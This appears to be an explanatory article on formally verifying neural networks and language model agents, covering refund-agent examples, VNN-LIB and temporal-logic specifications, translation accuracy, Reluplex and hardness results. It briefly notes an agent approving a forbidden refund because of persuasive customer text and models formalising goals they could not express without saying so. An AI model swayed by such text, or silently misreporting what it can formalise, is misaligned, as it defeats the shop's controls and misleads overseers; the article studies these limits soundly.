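# Formal verification of language model agents on bounded input domains

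## What a proof about a neural network or an agent says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, or to find a case where it doesn't. Chip makers have relied on it for decades, and some compilers and operating-system kernels have proofs too. Over roughly the past ten years, researchers have extended it to neural networks, and more recently to language models and the agents built on them. A proof about one of these systems covers a *bounded input domain*, which is a set of inputs fully described beforehand, such as a range of values for each number in the input, a finite list of sentences or a finite set of tool calls.

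### Networks, language models and agents

In a proof, a neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with a network that takes a single input x, doubles it, adds 1 and replaces any negative result with 0, so f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). The replacement step is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. Larger networks stack thousands or billions of such operations in layers, and training sets their constants, which are called weights.

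A language model is a neural network that works on text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model returns a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one at random according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that ends the response. A prompt therefore determines only the probability of each possible response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

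*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model, a set of tools it can call and an environment, such as a database, that the tools read and change. Each run leaves a trace of the tools called, their arguments and their results.

Consider an online shop whose agent handles refund requests of up to 1,000 dollars on purchases up to a year old. A language model reads the customer's message, looks up the order and passes the refund amount in dollars and the age of the purchase in days to a small neural network. The network returns one score for approving and one for refusing. The language model reads the scores and writes a response, which may include a call to the payment tool. The shop's one firm requirement is that the agent must not automatically approve a large refund (500 dollars or more) on an old purchase (90 days or more). Customers can still take a refusal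 to a human clerk.

### Every input, and not only the ones tried

A verifier tries to prove that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) satisfies a specification. Here f is the system, X is the bounded input domain, and the specification formally defines which outputs the system may give. For the refund network, X contains every combination of an amount from 500 to 1,000 dollars and an age from 90 to 365 days. The specification requires the score for refusing to be higher than the score for approving.

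A specification of this kind covers only part of correct behaviour. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or translate English into Hindi correctly, so people who verify networks check particular properties rather than full correctness. A network that refuses every request, including a ten-dollar refund on yesterday's purchase, would still satisfy the refund specification.

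A counterexample is an input in the domain for which the specification fails. Albarghouthi gives the example of a function that adds 1 to its input, with the claim that the result never exceeds 1 as long as the input is at most 0.1. The input 0.1 refutes this claim because it gives 1.1. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes as an x in the domain X that breaks the specification. If they can show that no such x exists, they have proved that the specification holds for all of X.

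Testing also looks for inputs that break the specification, but a passed test shows only that the system meets the specification on the input tried. ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid an intruder, illustrates this limit. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small neural networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, noted that earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, and judged this insufficient to show that networks with continuous inputs contain no faults.

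Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, later measured the shortfall. They simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million, with both aircraft at the same altitude in a hundred batches and the vertical gap between them closing in another hundred. The same-altitude batches produced about 17 near mid-air collisions each. The closing-gap batches averaged 0.07 each, and the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in those collisions. By working backwards from collision states, Bak and Tran found a collision in which it flew at 964 feet per second.

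Testing amounts to proof only when the domain is finite and small enough to run every case. If the shop counts in whole cents and whole days, the refund box holds about 13.8 million inputs, and a computer can run a small network on all of them. Bak and Tran did the same by rounding the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft to a grid. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Five inputs with a thousand values each make 10^15 combinations, and a small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs. For domains like these, a verifier has to reason about whole regions of inputs at once.

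### How much to read into a verifier's answer

A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or no answer. It is *sound* if it never declares a false specification proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the specification or finds a counterexample. (*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine.) Soundness alone is not worth much, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and neither is completeness alone, because it sets no limit on how long the verifier takes. One property Katz and colleagues checked was that the score for "clear of conflict", the advice to keep the present course, stays below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower (a low score marks good advice). Their verifier proved this for 41 of the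 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four.

A counterexample is also easier for an outsider to check than a proof, because checking it takes only one run of the network. The organisers of the yearly competition for network verifiers checked the counterexamples they received this way, and when two tools disagreed, the tool that reported a violation had to produce a valid counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A verdict of "proved" can't be checked as easily. *SoundnessBench* (2024) warns that a verifier that is sound in theory can still contain programming errors that undermine its verdicts.

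A *certificate* is the proved statement together with its domain, its specification and the exact system it applies to. Without all of these, the statement is easy to misread. If the shop retrains its network, the weights change, and the old certificate doesn't apply to the network that now handles refunds. If the shop raises its limit to 2,000 dollars, requests above the old limit fall outside the domain, so the certificate doesn't cover them.

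### A network, a response, an action

Suppose a verifier has proved that the scoring network meets the refund specification, so that it scores refusal above approval for every input in the box. The agent can still make a forbidden payment. The language model may misread the date and pass on 12 days for an order that is 120 days old. The network then receives an input outside the box and may correctly favour approval. Or the network may clearly favour refusal, and the language model may approve the refund anyway because of persuasive text in the customer's message.

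Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A property like this concerns one run of one network. Bak and Tran connected the networks to a model of how aircraft move, which assumed perfect sensors, instant response to every command and an intruder that flies in a straight line. A search of this larger system usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow for the turn to help. In another the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the networks steered it back. The proofs were correct, but they didn't cover the motion of the aircraft or the combined effect of a series of commands.

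A proof about the language model needs a different kind of statement, since the same prompt can lead to many responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) takes one prompt and one *oracle*, a fixed procedure that labels a response as allowed or not allowed, and computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the total probability of the allowed responses. For the refund agent, the prompt could be one message and the record of an 800-dollar purchase made 200 days ago, and the oracle could reject any response that contains a payment call.

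Suppose the rejected responses are shown to have a total probability of at most one in a thousand. That is more than ordinary sampling would establish. If the probability were exactly one in a thousand, a tester who drew 300 responses would see no violation about three times out of four. But the bound still allows violations, and if the shop ran this prompt ten thousand times, it could expect up to ten forbidden approvals. If a customer adds a greeting, the result is a new prompt with its own distribution of responses, which the proof doesn't cover. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore limit their guarantees to the weights they verified, the prompts they studied, a maximum response length, and tokens drawn from the model's raw probabilities.

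The shop cares most about the payment itself, and it can get a proof about that without understanding either model. A *rule layer* is a set of explicit rules outside the model that decide which of its proposed actions the software carries out. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write such rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and prove that their software admits a tool call only if the rules permit it. With such a rule layer, the shop could guarantee that no payment of 500 dollars or more on a purchase 90 or more days old goes through, whatever the customer wrote and however the model interpreted it.

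This proof is the most useful one for the requirement as the shop stated it, but it covers almost nothing else the agent does. Sankar and colleagues write that their guarantee "concerns the execution boundary, not the model's reasoning". It assumes that the recorded facts match reality, that every consequential call passes through the check, and that the rules are the right ones. The refund agent could still write to the customer that 800 dollars are on their way, because a message is not a payment call. It could also pay out 400 dollars twice on the same old order, unless the rules take earlier payments into account. The certificate for the rule layer would remain true even if the scoring network violated its specification by favouring approval at every point of the box.

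A proof about an agent's plan does not establish what the agent will do, because the model that carries out the plan may depart from it. For this reason, He and colleagues verify a language model's plan before the agent calls any tool, then check every call again during the run.

Research is also split between verifying neural networks and verifying agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of language model agents, and excludes work on neural network verification unless it deals with agents' plans. A reader who sees an agent described as "formally verified" should therefore check which part of it the proof covers.

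### Close to one input, or across the whole range

Proofs about networks also differ greatly in how much of the input domain they cover. Most existing work, according to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), concerns *local robustness*, which means that the network's decision stays the same for every input within a small distance of one reference input. For the refund network, the reference could be 800 dollars and 200 days, and the proof could cover everything within 10 dollars and 5 days of that point. This is about 0.15 per cent of the box of large, old refunds. In one of the image benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, the distance is 1/255 per pixel value, which is one step on the usual brightness scale.

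A local proof establishes that a decision is stable, but the decision may still be wrong. If the network wrongly approves the 800-dollar refund, a robustness proof around that point shows that it also wrongly approves all the neighbouring ones. The distance over which the decision is stable at one point also can't be inferred from the distance at another. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network. At one point, they found an input within a distance of 0.05 that changed the network's advice, and they could prove stability only at 0.025. At another, they proved stability out to 0.1, the largest distance they tried.

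The refund specification makes a broader claim, because it covers every large, old refund in the shop's range and specifies the right answer. Another way to cover a whole range is *global robustness*, which compares any two nearby inputs wherever they lie. Katz and colleagues require that the scores for nearby inputs differ by no more than a set amount. They could not require the decision itself to stay the same, because any network that approves some requests and refuses others has a boundary between the two, and requests on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close. Their verifier had to analyze two copies of the network at once, without a small region to limit the search, and it worked only for small networks.

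Claims about wide input domains are harder to prove, sometimes because they are false. Bak and Tran tried to prove ACAS Xu safe over its full operating range, in which the system's own aircraft flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, but they found collisions. When they restricted that speed to between 1,000 and 1,200, they proved the version of the system that rounds its inputs safe in about half an hour. The collision at 964 feet per second is just below that restricted range.

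## Languages for stating what must hold

Before a verifier can prove anything about the refund agent, somebody has to write the requirement in a formal language. Different requirements suit different languages. Some languages describe the numbers that enter and leave a network, and others describe the order of tool calls. Some requirements are easiest to write as a program that inspects the agent's response. The requirement usually starts as an English sentence, and if that sentence is mistranslated, the agent can pass verification and still violate the original requirement.

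### Limits on a network's inputs and outputs

Most network verifiers read VNN-LIB, a text format for properties of neural networks. The yearly competition described by Ladner and colleagues has used the format since its second edition. The network is in a separate file, normally in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained networks. The VNN-LIB file lists conditions on the network's inputs and outputs that together describe a violation of the property.

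The refund rule is shortest for a simplified scoring network. Its first input, x1, is the amount divided by 1,000 dollars, and its second, x2, is the age of the purchase divided by 100 days. It returns a single score s, and a score of at least 0 means approval. Suppose the shop wants this network to refuse every refund of 800 to 1,000 dollars on a purchase 60 to 100 days old. A violation is then an input with x1 between 0.8 and 1, x2 between 0.6 and 1, and s at least 0. In VNN-LIB 2.0, after an opening line that gives the version, the query looks like this:

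```
(declare-network refund
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output S real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.8))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.6))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (>= S[0] 0.0))
```

Indices start at 0, so X[0] is x1 and X[1] is x2. The verifier searches for values of x1 and x2 that make all five assertions true. If it finds some, say 850 dollars and 70 days with a score of 0.2, the query is *satisfiable* and those values are a counterexample. If no such values exist, the query is *unsatisfiable*, so s is below 0 everywhere in the box and the property holds.

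An easy mistake is to put the desired outcome, s below 0, in the last line. The verifier would then return "satisfiable" as soon as it found one refused request, and "unsatisfiable" would mean that the network approves every request in the box. If the line used "greater than 0" instead of "at least 0", a network that scores exactly 0 somewhere in the box could pass, even though the agent would approve that refund.

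Until this year, VNN-LIB had no exact definition. Every team wrote its own parser for version 1.0, and the tools accepted slightly different files. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give the language a formal grammar and define the mathematical meaning of each query. They also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs, to make sure it is consistent. ONNX, which they do not control, has no formal definition and keeps changing, so they recommend recording its version with every verification result. A certificate for the refund network should include the ONNX version.

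Version 2.0 also requires a declared type for every input and output. A deployed network calculates with rounded numbers, but many verifiers treat it as if it used exact ones, and version 1.0 gave users no way to specify which they meant. The type `real` in the refund query lets the verifier use exact arithmetic, so the result may not hold for the network as it runs. For example, a score of minus one ten-millionth in exact arithmetic could come out as 0 on the shop's computer, and the agent would approve the refund.

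The largest gain in version 2.0 is that one query can involve several networks, or several runs of the same one. The shop might want an older purchase never to score higher than a newer one for the same amount. A violation of this rule is a pair of requests, so the query has to describe two runs. Query writers used to merge two copies of the network into one ONNX file, so the verified file was not the deployed one. Now they declare the network twice and mark the second declaration as equal to the first, and the verifier can reuse its analysis of one copy for the other. Another marker covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as the scoring network before and after retraining.

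Ladner and colleagues also list nonlinear operations among the additions, whereas Roy and colleagues write that the arithmetic is the same as in version 1.0. In either case, the new grammar lets an author multiply one variable by another, for example to limit the product of the amount and the age. Adoption has been quick, and every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 specification, although some tools fell back on the old format when a specification contained a construct they didn't support.

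The organisers also began reading specifications more literally. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that missed a limit by a small tolerance. One tool could prove the refund rule for requests of 800 dollars or more while another "refuted" it with a request for 799.99 dollars, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has had to lie exactly within the stated limits.

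### The order of an agent's actions

VNN-LIB can't express the order of events, so it can't state the rule that the agent must check a customer's identity before it pays out money. For rules like this, researchers mostly use temporal logic, which underlies 13 of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed. The most common variety, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes a sequence of steps. At each step, certain basic statements are true or false. For the refund agent, each tool call is a step. The statement `pay` is true when the agent calls the payment tool, and `id_ok` is true when an identity check succeeds.

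LTL adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". *Always a* means that a is true at every step, and *eventually a* means that it is true at some step. *a until b* means that b is true at some step and a is true at every step before it. Logicians first defined these operators for infinite sequences. Because an agent's run is finite, Dantas and colleagues use the finite version, LTLf, in which *eventually* means by the end of the run.

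The identity rule then looks like this, where W stands for *weak until*:

```
(not pay) W id_ok
```

No payment may take place until an identity check has succeeded. Weak until differs from plain until only in that it also holds if `id_ok` never becomes true, as long as no payment takes place. This matters for customers who only ask a question. The table compares the rule with two formulas that look similar.

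| Tool calls, in order | (not pay) W id_ok | (not pay) until id_ok | if eventually pay, then eventually id_ok |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up order, check identity, pay | holds | holds | holds |
| look up order, pay, check identity | broken | broken | holds |
| look up order, reply | holds | broken | holds |

Even the correct formula lets the agent pay any number of times after one successful check. If the shop wants a new check for every payment, it has to add that after each payment there must be no further payment until `id_ok`. This addition must not require another step after the payment, or every run that ends with a payment would break the rule.

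The original refund requirement is simple in LTL: always not (`pay` and `large` and `old`). But LTL treats `large` and `old` only as true or false, so code outside the formula has to read the tool call and decide whether 500 dollars counts as large. LTL doesn't add up amounts either, so a rule against splitting an 800-dollar refund into two payments needs code that keeps a running total.

Planning languages are another way to specify the order of actions. The most common is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which an author lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. If `pay` requires `id_ok`, no valid plan includes `pay` before `id_ok` is true. Companies that sell agent platforms have their own policy languages, whose rules mostly permit or forbid individual tool calls.

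VNN-LIB and rules about tool calls don't cover what the agent writes to the customer. To check that text, the shop needs an oracle, which checks the whole response. Any fixed program can serve as an oracle, so oracles can express far more than short formulas. But a solver can't analyze a general program as easily as a few inequalities, and the program may contain mistakes. For example, an oracle that searches for the words "refund approved" would miss "your money is on its way".

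### How often translations from English are right

Few shop owners write temporal logic. A language model can translate their rules for them, but the translation may be wrong. Dantas and colleagues call this translation the bottleneck of the field. They report that only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into PDDL on one benchmark were semantically correct, meaning they described the intended task.

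Both numbers come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that are now old. Its dataset contains 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and PDDL problems from three toy settings: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The models received a description and the list of possible actions, and had to write down the starting situation and the goal. A program then checked whether the result was equivalent to the reference solution, regardless of object names. Without examples, GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1 per cent of cases and a solvable problem in 94.4 per cent, but the right problem in only 24.8 per cent. The 34.2 per cent is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, after extra training on the task. Many of the errors were rather technical. The models kept adding object types, which two of the three settings don't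 use, and scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this.

Newer models do far better on the same benchmark. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested each model on about 60 of the benchmark's problems. On the first attempt and without examples, GPT-5.5 got 93.2 per cent right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 96.7 per cent. The small GPT-4.1-mini got only 18.3 per cent in the same set-up, so the high scores weren't simply due to an easier sample. The review's figure therefore doesn't reflect what current models can do.

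The newer results are less reassuring for rules that involve numbers. On problems with quantities or durations, GPT-5.5's first attempts matched the reference in 6.7 per cent of cases and Opus 4.7's in 23.3 per cent. This test is strict, because a problem can differ from the reference and still be faithful to the description. But Rosa and colleagues also found real omissions, such as starting values and optimisation targets.

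Language models seem able to formalise most goals that people write in their own words. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from colleagues at a company that tests video games. More than half of the goals were written by people who had never used PDDL. Six models from 2025 handled 92 to 96 per cent of the goals correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the vocabulary provided, but each model wrote a formula for two to four of these 45 instead of saying so. A model could make the same mistake with a shop rule such as "be generous to loyal customers" if nothing in the shop's formal vocabulary stands for loyalty.

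The most recent figures for translating natural language into temporal logic are from November 2026, in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* by Schön, Banse and colleagues. They counted a translation as correct if it allowed exactly the same sequences as the reference formula. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 91.0 per cent on instructions for a robot that visits places and moves objects, and 97.2 per cent on commands for a mine rover. GPT-6 Astra scored one to three points lower. On sentences that need nested operators, the two models reached only 74.0 and 73.3 per cent.

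Nesting seems to make translation hard. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) reports that success falls as formulas grow larger and their temporal operators are nested more deeply, while the length of the English sentence has a less consistent effect. The identity rule has a single temporal operator, but the rule "whenever a customer disputes a charge, make no payment until a clerk has replied" has one inside another.

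Models also tend to leave out half of a two-sided rule. One requirement tested in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) was that only the person who started a call may talk, while everyone else may only listen. The formulas often covered only the speaker or only the listeners. The models translated most other requirements in the test nearly perfectly.

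All these percentages depend on how the researchers decide that a translation is right. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) tests translation into a logic for stating what an agent can bring about whatever others do. GPT-5.4 matched the reference text exactly in 21.3 per cent of cases, but a language model acting as judge accepted 69.4 per cent. Exact matching rejects equivalent formulas that are written differently, and a judge can be wrong. Equivalence checks like those of Zuo and Schön avoid both problems, but they need a correct reference formula, which a shop writing its rule for the first time doesn't have.

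### A correct proof of the wrong rule

Suppose a translator forgets that x2 counts hundreds of days and writes that it lies between 60 and 100. The verifier then examines purchases that are 6,000 to 10,000 days old, or roughly 16 to 27 years. The network may well refuse all of those, in which case the verifier correctly returns "unsatisfiable". The shop takes this as proof that its rule holds, although the verifier checked no purchases between 60 and 100 days old.

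The last column of the table shows the same problem for temporal rules. The rule "If the agent ever pays, it checks identity at some point" allows the agent to pay first and check afterwards, even though it sounds close to the original and every well-behaved run satisfies it. A verifier would prove that agent correct. Dantas and colleagues call such results false assurance. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) contains real cases, in which GPT-5 translated plans into a formal model for a verifier to check, and some of the translations passed without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

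Making a rule too strict is less dangerous than making it too weak, because people usually notice the mistake. The verifier returns a counterexample, and someone looks at it and sees that the behaviour was fine. When a rule is too weak, the verifier returns a proof, and people rarely go back to check the rule.

### Checking the rule itself

The simplest safeguard is to test the rule before using it. The shop writes a few cases with expected verdicts, and a program evaluates the formula on each. A request for 850 dollars on an 80-day-old purchase should fall inside the refund query, but with the unscaled limits it doesn't. A run in which the agent pays before checking identity should break the temporal rule, but the "at some point" version accepts it. Cases at the edges, such as exactly 800 dollars and 60 days, are the most useful.

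A solver can find other faults without any expected answers. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic. Most had the form "if P, then Q". An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas with arithmetic can be satisfied, then checked four things:

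- Can all the rules be true together? If not, they contradict each other.
- Can P ever happen? A rule about purchases over 400 days old never applies in a shop that takes requests for only a year.
- Can anything break the rule? If basic facts already exclude negative amounts, a ban on negative refunds adds nothing.
- Do the other rules already imply this one?

The dialysis rules contained no contradictions and no rules that could never apply, but two were redundant. One required an alarm when a pressure fell below its lower limit, and another required the pressure to stay well above that limit at all times. Together, they made the alarm's trigger impossible, and an engineer has to decide whether that was intended.

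The check for contradictions can miss rules that conflict only on some requests. Suppose one shop rule requires refunds within 14 days to go through automatically, and another forbids this for refunds of 500 dollars or more. The rules conflict over an 800-dollar purchase made three days ago, but the solver finds them consistent because both can hold for a 20-dollar request. To find the conflict, the shop has to test the rules specifically on requests to which both apply. The second check would catch the unscaled refund query, provided the shop has specified that no purchase is more than a year old. None of the four checks would catch the "at some point" rule, which is consistent but wrong.

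Hall and Eiers also used the solver to find ambiguous wording. They had the model translate each requirement five times, then used the solver to search for a situation that one version allowed and another ruled out. Twelve of the 64 requirements had conflicting translations. In one example, the versions differ on whether a temperature range includes its end points, 33 and 40 degrees. After the model rewrote the twelve sentences to remove the ambiguity, all the translations agreed. For the shop, the same method would reveal any disagreement between translations over whether "after 90 days" includes day 90. It fails if the model mistranslates a sentence the same way every time.

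Another option is to restrict the translator to a fixed catalogue of rule patterns. Schön and colleagues built a small model of this kind. It always produces a well-formed formula, and it translated 95.4 per cent of the mine rover commands correctly, close to the accuracy of the much larger models. Its accuracy can't exceed the share of intended rules that the catalogue covers. If it recognises no pattern, it returns a formula that is always true, which every agent satisfies. A shop that used such a translator would have to check for that formula.

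Someone who knows what the shop wants still has to review the translation. When Rosa and colleagues tried a language model as the reviewer, its verdicts matched their own on 13 of 24 translations. The model rejected eight faithful translations and accepted three unfaithful ones. A human reviewer who can't read logic can still judge concrete cases that the solver can generate, such as a refund on day 90 that one reading allows and another forbids.

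## How a solver proves a property over a region

A network containing only weighted sums would be easy to verify. Each output would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Over a box, such a sum is highest at the corner where every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. ReLUs make the problem hard. Each ReLU, or unit, turns a weighted sum z into max(0, z). The unit is on when z is positive and off when z is negative, so the network's formula depends on which units the input turns on.

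Even a network with only three ReLUs can be hard to interpret. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) presents a three-ReLU network that returns exactly the larger of its two inputs, then a second network with the same structure but different weights. The second network returns 9.026 for the inputs 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It seems to return roughly the larger input, but it is hard to tell from its weights what it computes.

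### Four formulas for one small network

The simplified refund network has only two units. Its inputs are still x1, the amount in thousands of dollars, and x2, the age of the purchase in hundreds of days:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
s  = h1 - h2 + 0.1
```

The agent refuses whenever the score s is below 0. For 900 dollars and 80 days, h1 is 0.1 and h2 is 0.7, so s is -0.5 and the agent refuses. To prove the shop's rule, the verifier has to show that s stays below 0 for every x1 from 0.8 to 1 and every x2 from 0.6 to 1.

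With two units that can each be on or off, the network has four formulas:

| h1 | h2 | Applies when | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 ≥ x2 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 1.1 - 2·x2 |
| on | off | x1 ≥ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 - x2 + 0.1 |
| off | on | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 1.1 - x1 - x2 |
| off | off | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0.1 |

Inside the shop's box, x1 + x2 is at least 1.4, so h2 is always on and two of the rows drop out. The sum that enters h1 ranges from -0.2 to 0.4, so h1 can be on or off and the verifier must check both cases. If h1 is on, s equals 1.1 - 2·x2, which reaches its maximum of -0.1 at 60 days. If h1 is off, x2 is at least as large as x1 and both are at least 0.8, so s is at most -0.5. The highest score in the box is therefore -0.1, and the property holds.

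Each case is a linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities, which computers can solve quickly. But every undecided unit doubles the number of cases, because each existing case splits into one where the unit is on and one where it is off. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there can be up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

An SMT solver can do this kind of case analysis automatically. Each unit becomes a logical statement that either z is at least 0 and h equals z, or z is at most 0 and h equals 0. The solver picks one side of each statement and checks whether the resulting linear program has a solution. If there is none, it goes back and tries the other side. According to Katz and colleagues, this works only for very small networks, and earlier dedicated tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. In 2017 they built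 Reluplex to avoid most of the case analysis.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts from values that satisfy all the equations but may violate some of the limits. It picks a variable that is outside its limits, moves it back inside and adjusts other variables to keep the equations true. It repeats this until every variable is within its limits, or one that is outside can't be moved any further toward them, which proves that there is no solution. Reluplex gives each unit two variables, one for the sum that goes in and one for the value that comes out. The two may be inconsistent for a while, and the algorithm repairs an inconsistency much as it repairs a violated limit.

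Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that feeds its input x to one unit and -x to another, then adds the two results. They ask whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1.

1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output has to equal the sum of the two units' values, so the solver raises the first unit's value to 0.5.
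3. The first unit now has 0 going in and 0.5 coming out, which is impossible for a ReLU. The solver raises the ingoing sum to 0.5.
4. This sum is the network's input, so the input becomes 0.5 as well. The second unit then receives -0.5 and correctly returns 0.

All conditions now hold, so the input 0.5 satisfies the query, and the solver found it without splitting on a unit. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It then assumes the unit is on, and if this leads to a contradiction, it assumes the unit is off.

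Two further techniques keep the number of splits low. During the search, the solver keeps deriving tighter limits on the variables, and these often show that a unit can only be on or only be off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the units settled all the rest. The solver also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it. If that is the fifth of eight nested splits, the solver can drop the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

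"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" compared Reluplex with four general SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks. Each program had four hours per query. Two of the SMT solvers answered none, the other two answered two each, and Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds.

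Proofs took much longer. For the property that "clear of conflict" keeps a good score when the intruder is distant and slow, the 41 successful proofs took about four and a half days in total. They needed 1.5 million splits, or about 37,000 per network, which is still a tiny fraction of 2^300.

Some of the properties were false. One was that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. Another counterexample, which took 11 hours to find, exposed a real discrepancy between one network and the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

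Researchers still build on the method, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Reluplex can still be very slow, and every other complete verifier probably can be too, because finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is *NP-complete*. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and researchers generally assume that no such algorithm exists.

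The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, every variable is true or false. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "a or b or not c", and at least one of them must hold. The task is to satisfy all the clauses at once. Katz and colleagues represent true as 1 and false as 0, then build the rest from sums and ReLUs:

- "Not a" becomes 1 - a.
- "a or b or c" becomes 1 - ReLU(1 - a - b - c). This is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0.
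- To combine the clauses, the network adds up their results. If there are m clauses, the output is m exactly when all of them hold.

A verifier that can decide whether the output m is possible therefore solves the puzzle, provided each input is restricted to 0 (false) or 1 (true). Without that restriction, the network can return m for a puzzle that has no solution. For example, no choice of true and false satisfies all four of the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". But if a and b are both 0.5, every clause evaluates to 1 and the network returns 4.

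The construction therefore needs an extra part that forces each input to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues had included one, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that it let through every value between 0 and 1. They replaced it with this expression:

```
ReLU(1/2 - x) + ReLU(x - 1/2) - 1/2
```

It equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1. At x = 0.5, for example, it is -0.5. If the specification requires this value to be 0 for every input, the half-true solutions disappear. (Katz and colleagues have since repaired their own version in a slightly different way.)

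Sälzer and Lange also showed that the difficulty comes from finding the right on-or-off state for every ReLU. Once those states are known, only one linear program is left to solve. For networks with a fixed number of ReLUs, the running time grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the problem. The problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so a simple structure doesn't help much if the layer has many units.

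Proving that a property holds for every input means showing that no violation exists, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this problem is co-NP-complete. Unlike a counterexample, a proof may have to cover an enormous number of cases, and there is no known general way to shorten it.

Researchers have looked for restrictions that would make the problem easier, such as limiting the number of units in each layer. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four units per layer, as long as there can be many layers. The proof encodes the puzzle's true and false values as base-4 digits of that one input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The problem is easy with one unit per layer, and still open for two or three.

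Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that adding a little random noise to the weights does not make hard networks easy to verify. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on the weights lining up exactly. The noise was about 1/2000 in size, on weights between -1 and 1, and the result already holds for networks with one hidden layer.

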